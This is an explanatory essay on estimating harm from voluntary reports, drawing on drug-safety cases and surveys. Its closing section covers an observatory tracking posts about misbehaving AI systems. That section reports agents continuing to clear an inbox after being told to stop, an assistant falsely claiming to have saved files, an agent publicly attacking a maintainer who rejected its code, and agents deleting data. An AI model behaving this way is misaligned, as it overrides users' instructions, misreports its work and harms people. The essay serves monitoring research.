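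News-based databases of AI incidents would have given a much odder picture. In one, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, after removing duplicates and general articles. In another, the AI Incident Database, their estimate of harmful conversations jumped from two to at least 10,000, almost entirely because of two entries that each summarised many cases. They describe six steps before a harm appears in such a database: someone must be able to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 60% of cases passed each step, fewer than 5% would reach the database.

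The totals also depend on a few people. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven contributors had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so the count could drop sharply if two or three of them paused. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, records each event once, whether it had one victim or thousands. It therefore does not use its counts to estimate how common failures are or which company's products are riskier.

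### Comparing groups when most people stay silent

Analysts who can't learn the reporting rate may still be able to compare one group with the average. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what they would have to assume. Their central quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, written ρ, which is the chance that a person reports harm divided by the chance that a person suffers it:

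ρ = P(report) ÷ P(harm)

If 1% of users suffer harm and 0.06% report harm, the ratio of reports to harm, ρ, is 0.06. For a group G, ρ_G = P(report | G) ÷ P(harm | G), where the vertical bar means "among people in". Mistaken reports count too, so a group that often blames the product for its own errors will have a high ρ_G.

Now compare the group's share of the reports with its share of all users. By Bayes' rule, dividing the first by the second gives P(report | G) ÷ P(report). Replacing each chance of reporting with ρ times the chance of harm gives:

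share of reports ÷ share of users = (ρ_G ÷ ρ) × [P(harm | G) ÷ P(harm)]

The term in square brackets is the group's relative risk, its rate of harm compared with the average for everyone. The analyst can observe the left-hand side but not ρ_G ÷ ρ, and so has to assume a limit for it. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then:

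relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In an example from Dai and colleagues, a group is over-represented 1.75 times and its ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, so its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

For AI, a group could be the people using one version of a model. Suppose version B has 20% of the users and 35% of the reports of deleted files, so its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. If its users are at most 1.25 times as likely to report a deletion as the average user, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. That average includes version B's users, so the other users' risk is at most 0.9 times the average, and version B's users have at least 1.56 times the risk of the others. The overall reporting rate cancels out, so the result is the same whether people report 6% of events or 0.06%. Unlike the disproportionality ratios used for drugs, this method compares a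 group's reports with its number of users, so complaints about other faults don't affect it.

The result depends heavily on b, which no one can estimate from the reports alone. If version B's users might be twice as likely to report, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 0.875, which is no evidence of extra danger. Users of a new version could well be that much more likely to report, because enthusiasts tend to switch first and post about what they find. Reporting also varies by occupation. Programmers are used to filing reports on public bug trackers, while nurses and solicitors may have to worry about confidentiality. The analyst could narrow the range for b by phoning a random sample of each group and asking whether they had lost files and, if so, whether they had reported it.

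The method also needs each group's share of users. A developer knows how many people use each version but may not know their occupations, and outsiders usually know neither. Each group's share of total use would be a better measure, because people who use a version more have more chances to run into problems. If version B's customers give it twice as many tasks as other customers give their versions, they will lose more files per person even if the risk per task is the same.

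Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's share of vaccinations from official figures, and went through the reports in order of arrival. They set the alarm to go off when a group's share of reports was more than twice its share of vaccinations.

Checking after every report would normally produce many false alarms. One of their tests avoids this by working like a gambler who starts with £1 for each group and, before each report, bets that it will come from that group. The odds are set so the gambler can expect to profit only if the group is over-represented by more than the chosen factor. Otherwise, the chance that £1 will ever grow to £290 by luck is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, raising an alarm only at £290 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, however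 often the analyst checks.

This test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports and about two months before advisers to the CDC noted the pattern. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May. The comparison overstates how well the method performs, because Dai and colleagues already knew to examine myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies from doctors could have prompted an analyst to choose it, but then the method would still have depended on individual accounts coming first.

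A second trial used American mortgage applications from 2019, for which the true pattern of refusals was known. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No one had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated three kinds of reporting behaviour and ran the gambling test on 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm and the true relative risk of the group that set it off.

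| Who reports | Over-representation of 1.2: reports needed | True relative risk | Over-representation of 1.8: reports needed | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even in the bottom row, where most reports came from people with weaker grounds for complaint, the test found groups that really were worse off. The formula does not guarantee this, because some groups in that simulation had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average, and 1.8 ÷ 2.7 is only 0.67. The good result therefore depended partly on the data. A quicker but less strict test failed there. With the threshold at 1.6, it flagged groups after 271 reports, but their true relative risk averaged only 1.05.

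The table gives numbers of reports received, which can also take a long time to accumulate. If 6% of harmed people report and nobody else does, 638 reports would arrive only after more than 10,000 people had been harmed. An AI company might replace the model before then.

### Learning the reporting rate from duplicates

Sometimes the reports themselves contain evidence of how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found it in a feature that most analysts throw away. When a tree falls in New York, several residents may tell the city about it. The first report establishes that the fallen tree exists. The number of further reports before an inspector arrives then shows how often people report a tree that is certainly there:

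reporting rate = further reports ÷ days between first report and inspection

Here is an invented example with three fallen trees.

| Tree | Days from first report to inspection | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 3 |

The rate is 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1 reports a day for each tree. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, a tree goes unreported for ten days on average. About 37% (e⁻¹) of trees cleared away after ten days will never appear in the records. The analyst must leave each tree's first report out of the count, because the table includes only trees that were reported. Including first reports would double the estimated rate to 0.2.

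Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to more than 200,000 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Root damage to pavements and sewers is harder to notice, and the delays were 111 and 221 days. People in richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods reported problems faster. A simple count of complaints would not have separated these differences in reporting from differences in the state of the trees. Liu and colleagues checked their method using storms, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened.

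Repeat reports of the same fault could help explain why reports rose from 60 to 90. If people have become 50% more willing to report, each known fault should attract about 50% more repeat reports a day. If the number of repeat reports per fault hasn't changed and more faults have appeared, the product has probably got worse. Doubling the number of users would also double the repeat reports, so the analyst should divide the repeat reports for each fault by the number of users who could have encountered it.

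Liu and colleagues suggest also using the method for software bugs, and it would suit some AI faults. If an update stops a coding agent from opening a common type of file, thousands of people meet the same fault and can report it separately, and the developer can record when it fixed the problem. The method fails for private faults. Liu and colleagues give the example of bed bugs in a flat, and a chatbot's bad advice to one person about a family quarrel is another.

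Reports must also be independent, which is hard to arrange online. Many users who find the fault already listed on a public bug tracker will say nothing, which makes the estimated reporting rate too low. It will be too high if users join a popular thread just to agree. A private form that hides other people's reports would reduce both problems. Someone must then recognise which reports describe the same fault. Anthropic's engineers could not do that with the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 until they had found the three causes, so the method could have measured the reporting rate only afterwards.

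### A quarter of a million answers a week

Even a developer with a billion users can't count on the volume of reports to make up for a low response rate. The clearest evidence comes from surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, because official records later showed the correct figures. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. By May 2021 it overestimated the share who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses in each round was 14 points too high. The third survey questioned only about 1,000 people at a time, but it drew them from a panel that recruited by post from a random sample of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. Its margin of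 error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The size of the error follows from a formula:

error = c × √[(N − n) ÷ n] × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. c is the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer would be, which is close to zero in a random sample. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) gives typical values for the Facebook survey in early 2021. The correlation was only 0.0079, the square root was 34 and σ was 0.49. Multiplying these gives an error of about 13 percentage points. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ ÷ √m, so the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of 1 ÷ (0.0079 × 34)², or 14 people.

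This loss is separate from the one caused by correlated errors of judgement. The error in the Facebook survey came from who answered it, even though they may all have told the truth about their own vaccination.

Ratings of an AI product can mislead when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave them. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 20% of whom are dissatisfied. If 0.2% of the dissatisfied users and 0.1% of the satisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 40,000 bad ratings and 80,000 good ones. If it treats these ratings as representative, it will conclude that 33% of users are dissatisfied, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. With ten times as many users, the margin of error would shrink, but the estimate would still be 33%.

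A constant error may not matter when the aim is to measure change. Bradley and colleagues warn against assuming the error is constant, because the Facebook survey's error was only a few points in January and grew later. Yang and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that the survey's estimates of weekly change were typically wrong by only 0.7 points, and were as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000 people. The survey also correctly showed that more women than men had received a dose, although it underestimated the gap.

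These findings are compatible because an error of 0.7 points a week is small, but adds up to about ten points over 14 weeks if it stays in the same direction. Self-selected reports should therefore reveal a sudden change better than a slow one, provided that the same kinds of people keep reporting. That assumption is weak when a new model is released, because the release changes who uses the product and what they try.

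A small change in which users choose to rate an AI's answers can shift the share of positive ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI may weaken people's control over their own lives, includes monthly samples of 42,857 rated exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The share of positive ratings fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November, which is too large a drop to be chance. The researchers warn that people who rate answers are not typical users, but consider trends in the ratings informative. However, the same drop would have occurred without any change in the answers if dissatisfied users had become 13% more likely to rate them, relative to satisfied users.

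### Hazards that nobody wants to report

All these methods assume that some of the people who see an event are willing to describe it, but people who use AI to steal, defraud or build a weapon are not. As Mengesha and colleagues put it, "attackers declare nothing", and failed attacks also go unreported. When they applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether either was becoming more or less dangerous. If the report-to-incidence ratio is zero, the number of events can't be estimated by scaling up the number of reports, because any multiple of zero is zero.

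*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may hide their use of AI at work or university when the rules forbid it, so incidents there may be common but rarely reported. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a banned chatbot and gets a bad summary would have to admit to using the chatbot in order to report the error.

Some victims cannot report harm themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and AI. All of them came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account. Harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

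For misuse, the useful reports come from the people it targets. The maintainers of curl noticed the flood of AI-written vulnerability reports without the senders telling them. Similarly, a bank's fraud team hears cloned voices, and an editor receives invented articles. These people have more reason to speak than ordinary users do, because the misuse wastes their time or loses them money, and they often see failed attempts as well as successful ones. Curl's team could say what share of reports was valid because it had received all of them. A fraud team that logs every suspicious call can also count the attempts it receives, whereas Mengesha and colleagues had to compare voice-clone fraud with the whole population at risk because they did not know how many people criminals had tried to deceive.

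Recipients may also not realise that AI was involved, and they can seldom name the model, so their reports can show that an attack has become common or convincing but not which system made it possible. They don't report attacks that fool them completely, such as a forged reference that an employer accepts. For the gravest hazards, their reports come too late. If someone gets useful instructions for making a pathogen, there is no victim to file a complaint until the pathogen is used. Until then, the only record may be in the developer's logs.

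## Reports prompted by publicity

News coverage or an official warning can make people much more likely to report a problem even when it has not become more common. Drug-safety researchers call the resulting rise in reports "stimulated reporting". In the best-known case, people reported problems with a pill whose active ingredient had not changed.

### The new thyroid tablet

About 70,000 New Zealanders with an underactive thyroid took thyroxine to replace the missing hormone. For more than 30 years, Eltroxin was the only brand the government approved and paid for. In 2007 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the inert ingredients, which gave the tablets a different size, colour and markings. Patients and doctors had sent 14 reports of side effects in 30 years with the old tablet, but sent more than 1,400 in 18 months with the new one (Colloca, 2023,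 *The Nocebo Effect*).

Independent tests found that the new tablet contained the same amount of thyroxine as the old one and delivered it to the body equally well. Other countries sold the same tablet without a comparable surge in reports. About half of the reported symptoms, such as tiredness and weight gain, could come from too little thyroxine, but others, such as itching and eye pain, could not.

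The timing and geography of the reports suggest that publicity played a large part. Newspapers began covering the story in June 2008. Reports peaked at 492 in September, when national television was covering it, and fell to 21 in November, after officials had announced an alternative brand. Three regions where local papers covered the story heavily had 22% of the country's population but accounted for 41% of the reports. Auckland, where there was less media coverage, had 31% of the population and accounted for 16%. Per head, people in the three regions reported about 3.6 times as often as people in Auckland. By the following June, about 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new tablet, yet reports had fallen almost to their old level.

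In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the number of reports in the months before and after three television stories. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. The second rise came from symptoms that the story had mentioned. After the third story, the median rose from 12 to 15.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

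Publicity doesn't explain all of the reports, however. Of the 294 that had arrived by July 2008, 43 came in the roughly eight months before the press coverage, well over a hundred times the old rate. Patients could see that their tablets had changed, so worry may explain some of these reports too. But tests of equivalence compare group averages, and as many as 5% of patients may have had a stronger or weaker effect from the new tablet. That would be 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports.

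*Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) argues that the coverage improved drug monitoring, because patients normally report so few of their reactions. Blood tests could have shown which patients were getting the wrong dose, but most early reports came without test results, according to a notice from Medsafe, the medicines regulator (*Media statement*, Scoop). British regulators later concluded that Medsafe had acted appropriately (*MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review*, Medsafe, 2013), but they were judging its procedures, not whether the patients were right.

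### What expecting harm can do

Someone who expects a treatment to cause harm may feel worse for that reason alone, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Colloca describes a trial of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with about 10,000 patients. For around five years, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug, and patients on it had no more muscle complaints than the others. They had more only in the next phase, when everyone knew who was taking it.

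Publicity can lead people to report a symptom they already had, to blame a medicine for it, or to feel a symptom they would not otherwise have had. It can also change their behaviour. Israel received the reformulated Eltroxin in February 2011, and media coverage of side effects peaked that October. *A Natural Experiment in Mass Media Modulated Pharmacokinetics* (Kahan et al., 2013) examined blood tests from 18,106 thyroxine patients in one health organisation. Average hormone readings changed no more than chance could explain after the new tablet arrived, then jumped after the coverage.

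Among 1,140 patients whose condition had been stable, 84.8% of test results were in the target range in February but only 67.5% were in December, before the figure recovered in January. Much of the drop came from extreme readings, which usually mean that a patient has stopped taking the pills. Kahan and colleagues read the notes of a small sample of patients with these readings and found that almost all had stopped. The coverage had apparently caused real thyroid problems, which an analyst who only counted reports would have blamed on the tablet. Kahan and colleagues could not rule out a small effect from the new tablet itself, because the records used the same code for both versions and did not show when each patient switched.

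Israeli officials nevertheless concluded that they had received too little information. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* (Schwartzberg, Berkovitch and colleagues, 2017) describes an official inquiry. Similar changes to the tablet had led to hundreds of reports in Denmark and New Zealand, but the company had not told Israel's health ministry and, according to Kahan and colleagues, had dismissed the New Zealand reports as the work of the media. Israeli doctors didn't know about the new formulation either, so at first they didn't connect their patients' symptoms with it. The inquiry also criticised the fact that doctors and hospitals had no duty to report side effects, and the ministry set up a drug-safety department in 2012. Even if publicity caused most of New Zealand's reports, a warning based on them would have helped Israeli doctors prepare their patients.

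### Symptoms named on television

Ten years after the change to Eltroxin, New Zealand had a similar episode when it moved 45,000 people taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic version. Two news outlets published three articles about patients' complaints in February and April 2018, and the main television news ran four items between September and November. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 in months with print coverage and 79 in months with television coverage.

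The study used an interrupted time series, which tests whether the level of a series changes at a known date. It also compared three symptoms that the television items named with three that they did not name and that had been similarly rare before the broadcasts.

| Symptom | Named on television | Monthly reports before any coverage | Monthly reports after television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
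| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps (electric-shock sensations) | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |

Only reports of suicidal thoughts clearly rose more than the others. Reports of dizziness, which the coverage hadn't mentioned, rose as much as reports of brain zaps, so the coverage seems to have increased reports of side effects in general, not just the ones it described. This comparison is imperfect because each report listed nearly three symptoms on average, and a viewer who wrote in about suicidal thoughts may have added dizziness to the same form. A better control would count unmentioned symptoms only in reports that list none of the mentioned ones.

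It's also unclear how much of the rise television caused. The second item reported that more than 200 people had already complained, so reports were also prompting coverage. The television coverage followed months of press stories, which may have left patients more worried than they had been in February. The main analysis covered only nine months, and its result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Reports of suicidal thoughts are also just as urgent when publicity prompts them.

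### Warnings that changed little

Official warnings often do not prompt more reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued an alert. For the 43 drugs with a long enough history, it also examined a sham alert, dated 15 months before the real one. Total reports rose by at least 1% in the six months after 21 of the 43 real alerts and 25 of the 43 sham ones. They rose by 50% or more after seven of each. Without the sham dates, the 21 rises could have been mistaken for evidence that the alerts stimulated reporting.

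AdverseEvents, Inc. paid for the study and employed four of its five authors. Its business was analysing these reports, so it had an interest in showing that they were dependable. The method could also miss a real effect, because Hoffman and colleagues left out the quarter in which each alert appeared. Eltroxin reports fell from 492 to 21 in two months, and a burst that short could occur within the omitted quarter. The researchers also had no figures on prescriptions. If an alert led doctors to prescribe a drug 30% less and made the remaining patients 43% more likely to report, the number of reports wouldn't change.

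The sham dates were a poor control for longer periods. The year after a sham alert included most of the run-up to the real one, when the problem that led to the alert was probably already producing more reports. For the side effects named in the alerts, the median change was a rise of 59% in the year after a sham alert and a fall of 5% in the year after a real one.

Other studies of alerts also give mixed results. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, which uses "notoriety bias" to mean distortion by publicity, found that reports rose after FDA warnings for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20. After four of 16 FDA advisories issued between 2010 and 2015, the odds that a report concerned the named side effect rose fourfold to fortyfold, and some of the largest increases involved drugs that had drawn many lawsuits. France's database held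 no reports of heart-valve disease with the Parkinson's drug pergolide before a safety alert, and 63 afterwards. Later research confirmed that pergolide can damage heart valves, so a surge after a warning may be largely true cases that doctors had not previously recognised.

Drug companies facing lawsuits often blame law firms' advertising for adverse event reports about their drugs. In *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, Tippett and Chen compared 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs with a year of national television advertising and found no link between the two. But reports were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% higher after news coverage. Tippett and Chen suggest that viewers may distrust the advertisements, already know about the risk, or call the law firm instead of the FDA. Lawyers sent 6% of all the reports but 68% of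 those about testosterone. FDA officials have warned that reports connected with lawsuits can affect the detection of safety signals (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*).

Publicity can produce an enormous surge in reports, but these results show that it usually doesn't. The results differ partly because researchers chose their cases differently. They studied Eltroxin and venlafaxine because reports had surged, whereas the alert studies include many warnings that few patients ever heard of. The form of the publicity probably matters too. A television interview with a suffering patient gives viewers someone to identify with, but many FDA alerts are notices to doctors. The earlier number of reports also matters. A few hundred extra reports were a huge increase for a drug that had 14, but would be hardly noticeable for one with thousands.

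### How a flood of reports hides others

A surge of reports on one subject can also distort the figures for products that nobody was discussing, through the same masking that hid myocarditis among reports on COVID-19 vaccines. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) measured how far this distortion spread to other medicines. In 2021, reports solely about COVID-19 vaccines made up 49% of all reports added to the World Health Organization's database.

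Many vaccine reports mentioned headaches, which made headache reports for other drugs stand out less. Across three databases, 387 drugs had an unusually large share of headache reports when researchers excluded the vaccine reports, but only 221 did when researchers included them. FDA's drug database was unaffected because the agency kept vaccine reports separately. FDA is now combining its databases, so its analysts may have to separate the vaccine reports themselves.

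The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of model A and the deleted files. Suppose a viral story brings in another 800 reports.

| Subject of the 800 extra reports | Deleted files, model A | Deleted files, other models | Proportional reporting ratio for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reports | 40 of 800 | 60 of 4,200 | 3.5 |
| Model B deletes files | 40 of 800 | 860 of 5,000 | 0.3 |
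| Model B flatters users | 40 of 800 | 60 of 5,000 | 4.2 |
| Model A flatters users | 40 of 1,600 | 60 of 4,200 | 1.8 |

Model A handles files the same way in every row, yet its ratio ranges from 0.3 to 4.2. The extra reports can cause this even if they are all true. The usual remedy is to recalculate the ratio without them, which is easy for reports about a named vaccine but harder for vague complaints that a model "got worse".

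### Release days and rumours of weakened models

AI products meet many of the conditions in which health scares develop. MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023), in *Health Scares*, find that scares tend to involve new technology that people don't understand and changes they can't control, and that distrust of the authorities makes official reassurance less effective. Many New Zealanders thought the Eltroxin change was a way to save public money, although the new tablet cost more. AI users have similar suspicions when a company replaces a model without asking them, and some conclude that it has secretly weakened the model to save computing power. The Claude Code episode showed that such a rumour can accompany a real fault.

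A viral complaint could produce a large surge in genuine reports even if the model had not become any worse. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, people noticed 30% of events and reported 1% of those, which produced six genuine reports a week. If a popular post raised these shares to 60% and 5%, there would be 60 a week.

Users' expectations may change how they use a model, though they can't change the model itself. Someone who distrusts a model may interrupt it more, or add so many warnings to a request that the answer gets worse. Their problems would be real but caused by the rumour, like those of the Israeli patients who stopped taking their pills. Complaints may also stop for reasons unrelated to quality. Eltroxin reports collapsed once patients knew they would be able to choose another brand. Similarly, a fall in complaints after a company brings back an old model doesn't prove the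 new one was worse.

On release days, publicity mostly encourages reports of success. Suppose 50 people a week try to build a certain kind of game with the old model and 60% succeed. At the new model's launch, the company shows it building such a game, and 1,000 people try it that week. If the new model is no better, successes will still rise from 30 to 600. Failures will rise from 20 to 400, but people may be less inclined to post about them.

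Publicity also distorts the record of a new product more easily than that of an old one. After a television programme about antidepressants, a few extra reports had a large relative effect on the record of escitalopram, which had not been on sale for long, while years of low reporting diluted the effect for older drugs. An AI model released last week has no earlier years of reports to dilute the effect of publicity.

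### Checking for the effect of publicity

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* advises analysts to rule out stimulated reporting before they blame a drug. Analysts who study reports about AI could adapt three methods from the drug studies.

An analyst can estimate how much complaints normally vary by picking 40 ordinary days as sham dates and calculating how far complaints rose or fell in the week after each. If complaints tripled after a viral post but never rose by more than 60% after the sham dates, normal variation is an unlikely explanation. The rise could still come from the post or a fault. The sham dates should be well away from releases and outages, and from the weeks just before the post, when a real fault might already have been causing complaints. Rivals' release days are a useful second comparison. If complaints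 about model A rise whenever another company launches something, some of them probably reflect envy or renewed attention.

Complaints that nobody has publicised can serve as controls, as dizziness did in the antidepressant study. Suppose a post about deleted files goes viral, and reports of deleted files rise from 20 a week to 120. Meanwhile, reports of billing errors and failed logins, from people who don't mention files, rise from 30 a week to 90. A greater general readiness to complain would explain a threefold rise in reports of deleted files. The remaining doubling may be due to a fault or to people looking specifically for missing files. The analyst has to choose controls that the suspected fault could not cause, and choose them before seeing the figures.

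The dates of the events themselves can help separate those two explanations. Suppose a developer changed its product on 1 March and the viral post appeared on 15 March. The analyst collects all the reports, including those made after the post, and dates each deletion from the product's logs rather than users' memories, because someone who has read that the trouble began on 1 March may remember it that way. If 30 deletions happened in the last two weeks of February and 90 in the first two weeks of March, deletions probably became more common before anyone could have read the post. If the figures are 30 and 32, the post probably drew attention to a problem that was already there. Users remember recent losses better, so a slightly higher second figure means little.

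Drug regulators rarely have such exact records, but they can at least separate out the reports that arrived before the publicity. In New Zealand, that would have left 43 reports about Eltroxin, few enough for officials to ask each of those patients for a blood test.

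## Counting posts about misbehaving AI systems

The Loss of Control Observatory is the fullest attempt so far to monitor AI hazards through users' posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people show an AI system acting against its user's wishes. It compares the number of these posts with the general volume of complaints, much as the drug studies compared publicised symptoms with unpublicised ones. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of results.

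They set out to find scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that the system's user or developer doesn't want. Most evidence of scheming had come from experiments, and critics had objected that these were artificial, relied on anecdotes and sometimes prompted the behaviour they reported. Everyday use isn't artificial in this way, but posts about it are still anecdotes.

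The observatory's count covers much more than scheming because it also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs only one of the two elements. An AI agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies, as does a chatbot that claims to have done work it hasn't. In one case, an agent kept clearing a user's inbox after the user told it to stop. In another, a coding assistant twice said it had saved some files when it had not, and the user lost them.

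### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any text in screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Software grouped high-scoring posts that seemed to describe the same event.

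| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A post scores 4 if the behaviour is unusual but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation is still plausible. It scores 5 if a transcript or screenshot makes misbehaviour more likely than an ordinary mistake, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is slightly doubtful. A post with no transcript is supposed to score 0, however alarming its claim.

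Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintains a popular software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. According to the model's scoring instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should, in aggregate, be a reliable guide to trends. Only 30 incidents scored that high, but the published trend uses all 698.

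Removing duplicates mattered because 112 of the 895 reports concerned the emptied inbox. The software first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups with at least slightly similar wording if they named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, which left 690. A review of every group with three or more posts raised the total to 698. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

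The review corrected some errors and introduced others. It separated six posts about Claude deleting data, which the software had wrongly merged although they described six different events. But it also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although two described the same deleted database, two described the same wiped codebase and one was a round-up. The database case appears to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The review left 11 posts about a deleted home folder as a single incident, even though they were spread over 90 days, almost as long as the Replit posts. These inconsistencies have little effect on the total, since undoing all of the software's later merges would raise it only to 809.

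### The test on 52 posts

To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts, and nine language models scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores, and the researchers chose it for the job.

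An average of two experts' scores contains less random error than one expert's score, so it is easier to agree with. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the average of two experts who agree at 0.70 has a reliability of 2 × 0.70 ÷ 1.70, or 0.82. A third expert of the same quality should then agree with that average at √(0.70 × 0.82), or about 0.76. Opus 4.6 did about as well as that, so its result does not mean that it judged better than an expert. It was also the best of nine models on these posts, so it may do slightly worse on others.

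The test is less informative about false alarms. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for, but only about one in 200 screened posts became a credible report. If the model wrongly passed one unsuitable post in 1,000, about 183 of the 895 reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

Counting posts also cannot show whether a screenshot is genuine. The model is instructed to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but a careful forgery could still pass. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this risk and cite the Yellow Card scheme as a precedent. When a decision depends on a particular case, they suggest contacting the person who posted it.

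### What grew faster than complaints

The main finding is that incidents increased almost fivefold between the first and last 32 days of the study.

| Measure | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 times |
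| Incidents per 1,000 negative posts | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 times |

Chance can't plausibly explain a rise this large. Nor can a general increase in talk about AI misbehaving. If incidents had grown only as fast as screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last period, not 319. A regression over all five months gives a similar answer. Incidents grew by about 47% a month, and by about 27% a month after the researchers allowed for the number of screened and negative posts. (Their statistical appendix puts the growth in negative posts at 1.39 times, not 1.3, which makes little difference.)

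A steady rate of false alarms can't explain the rise either. If one in every 1,000 screened posts were a false report, about 31 of the first 65 incidents and 53 of the last 319 would be false. Removing them would leave 34 and 266, an even steeper increase. False alarms could explain the rise only if their rate had increased, which is possible if more posts showed agents making mistakes with files. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a folder looks more disobedient than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer.

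Several other explanations are consistent with the comparison. One is that people used agents much more. An agent working on someone's files can delete a folder, which a chatbot that only writes text can't do, so incidents could multiply as more people used agents. Meanwhile, complaints about AI, most of which concern other things, could grow slowly. If agent use roughly tripled in four months, that could explain all the growth left unexplained by the rise in screened posts.

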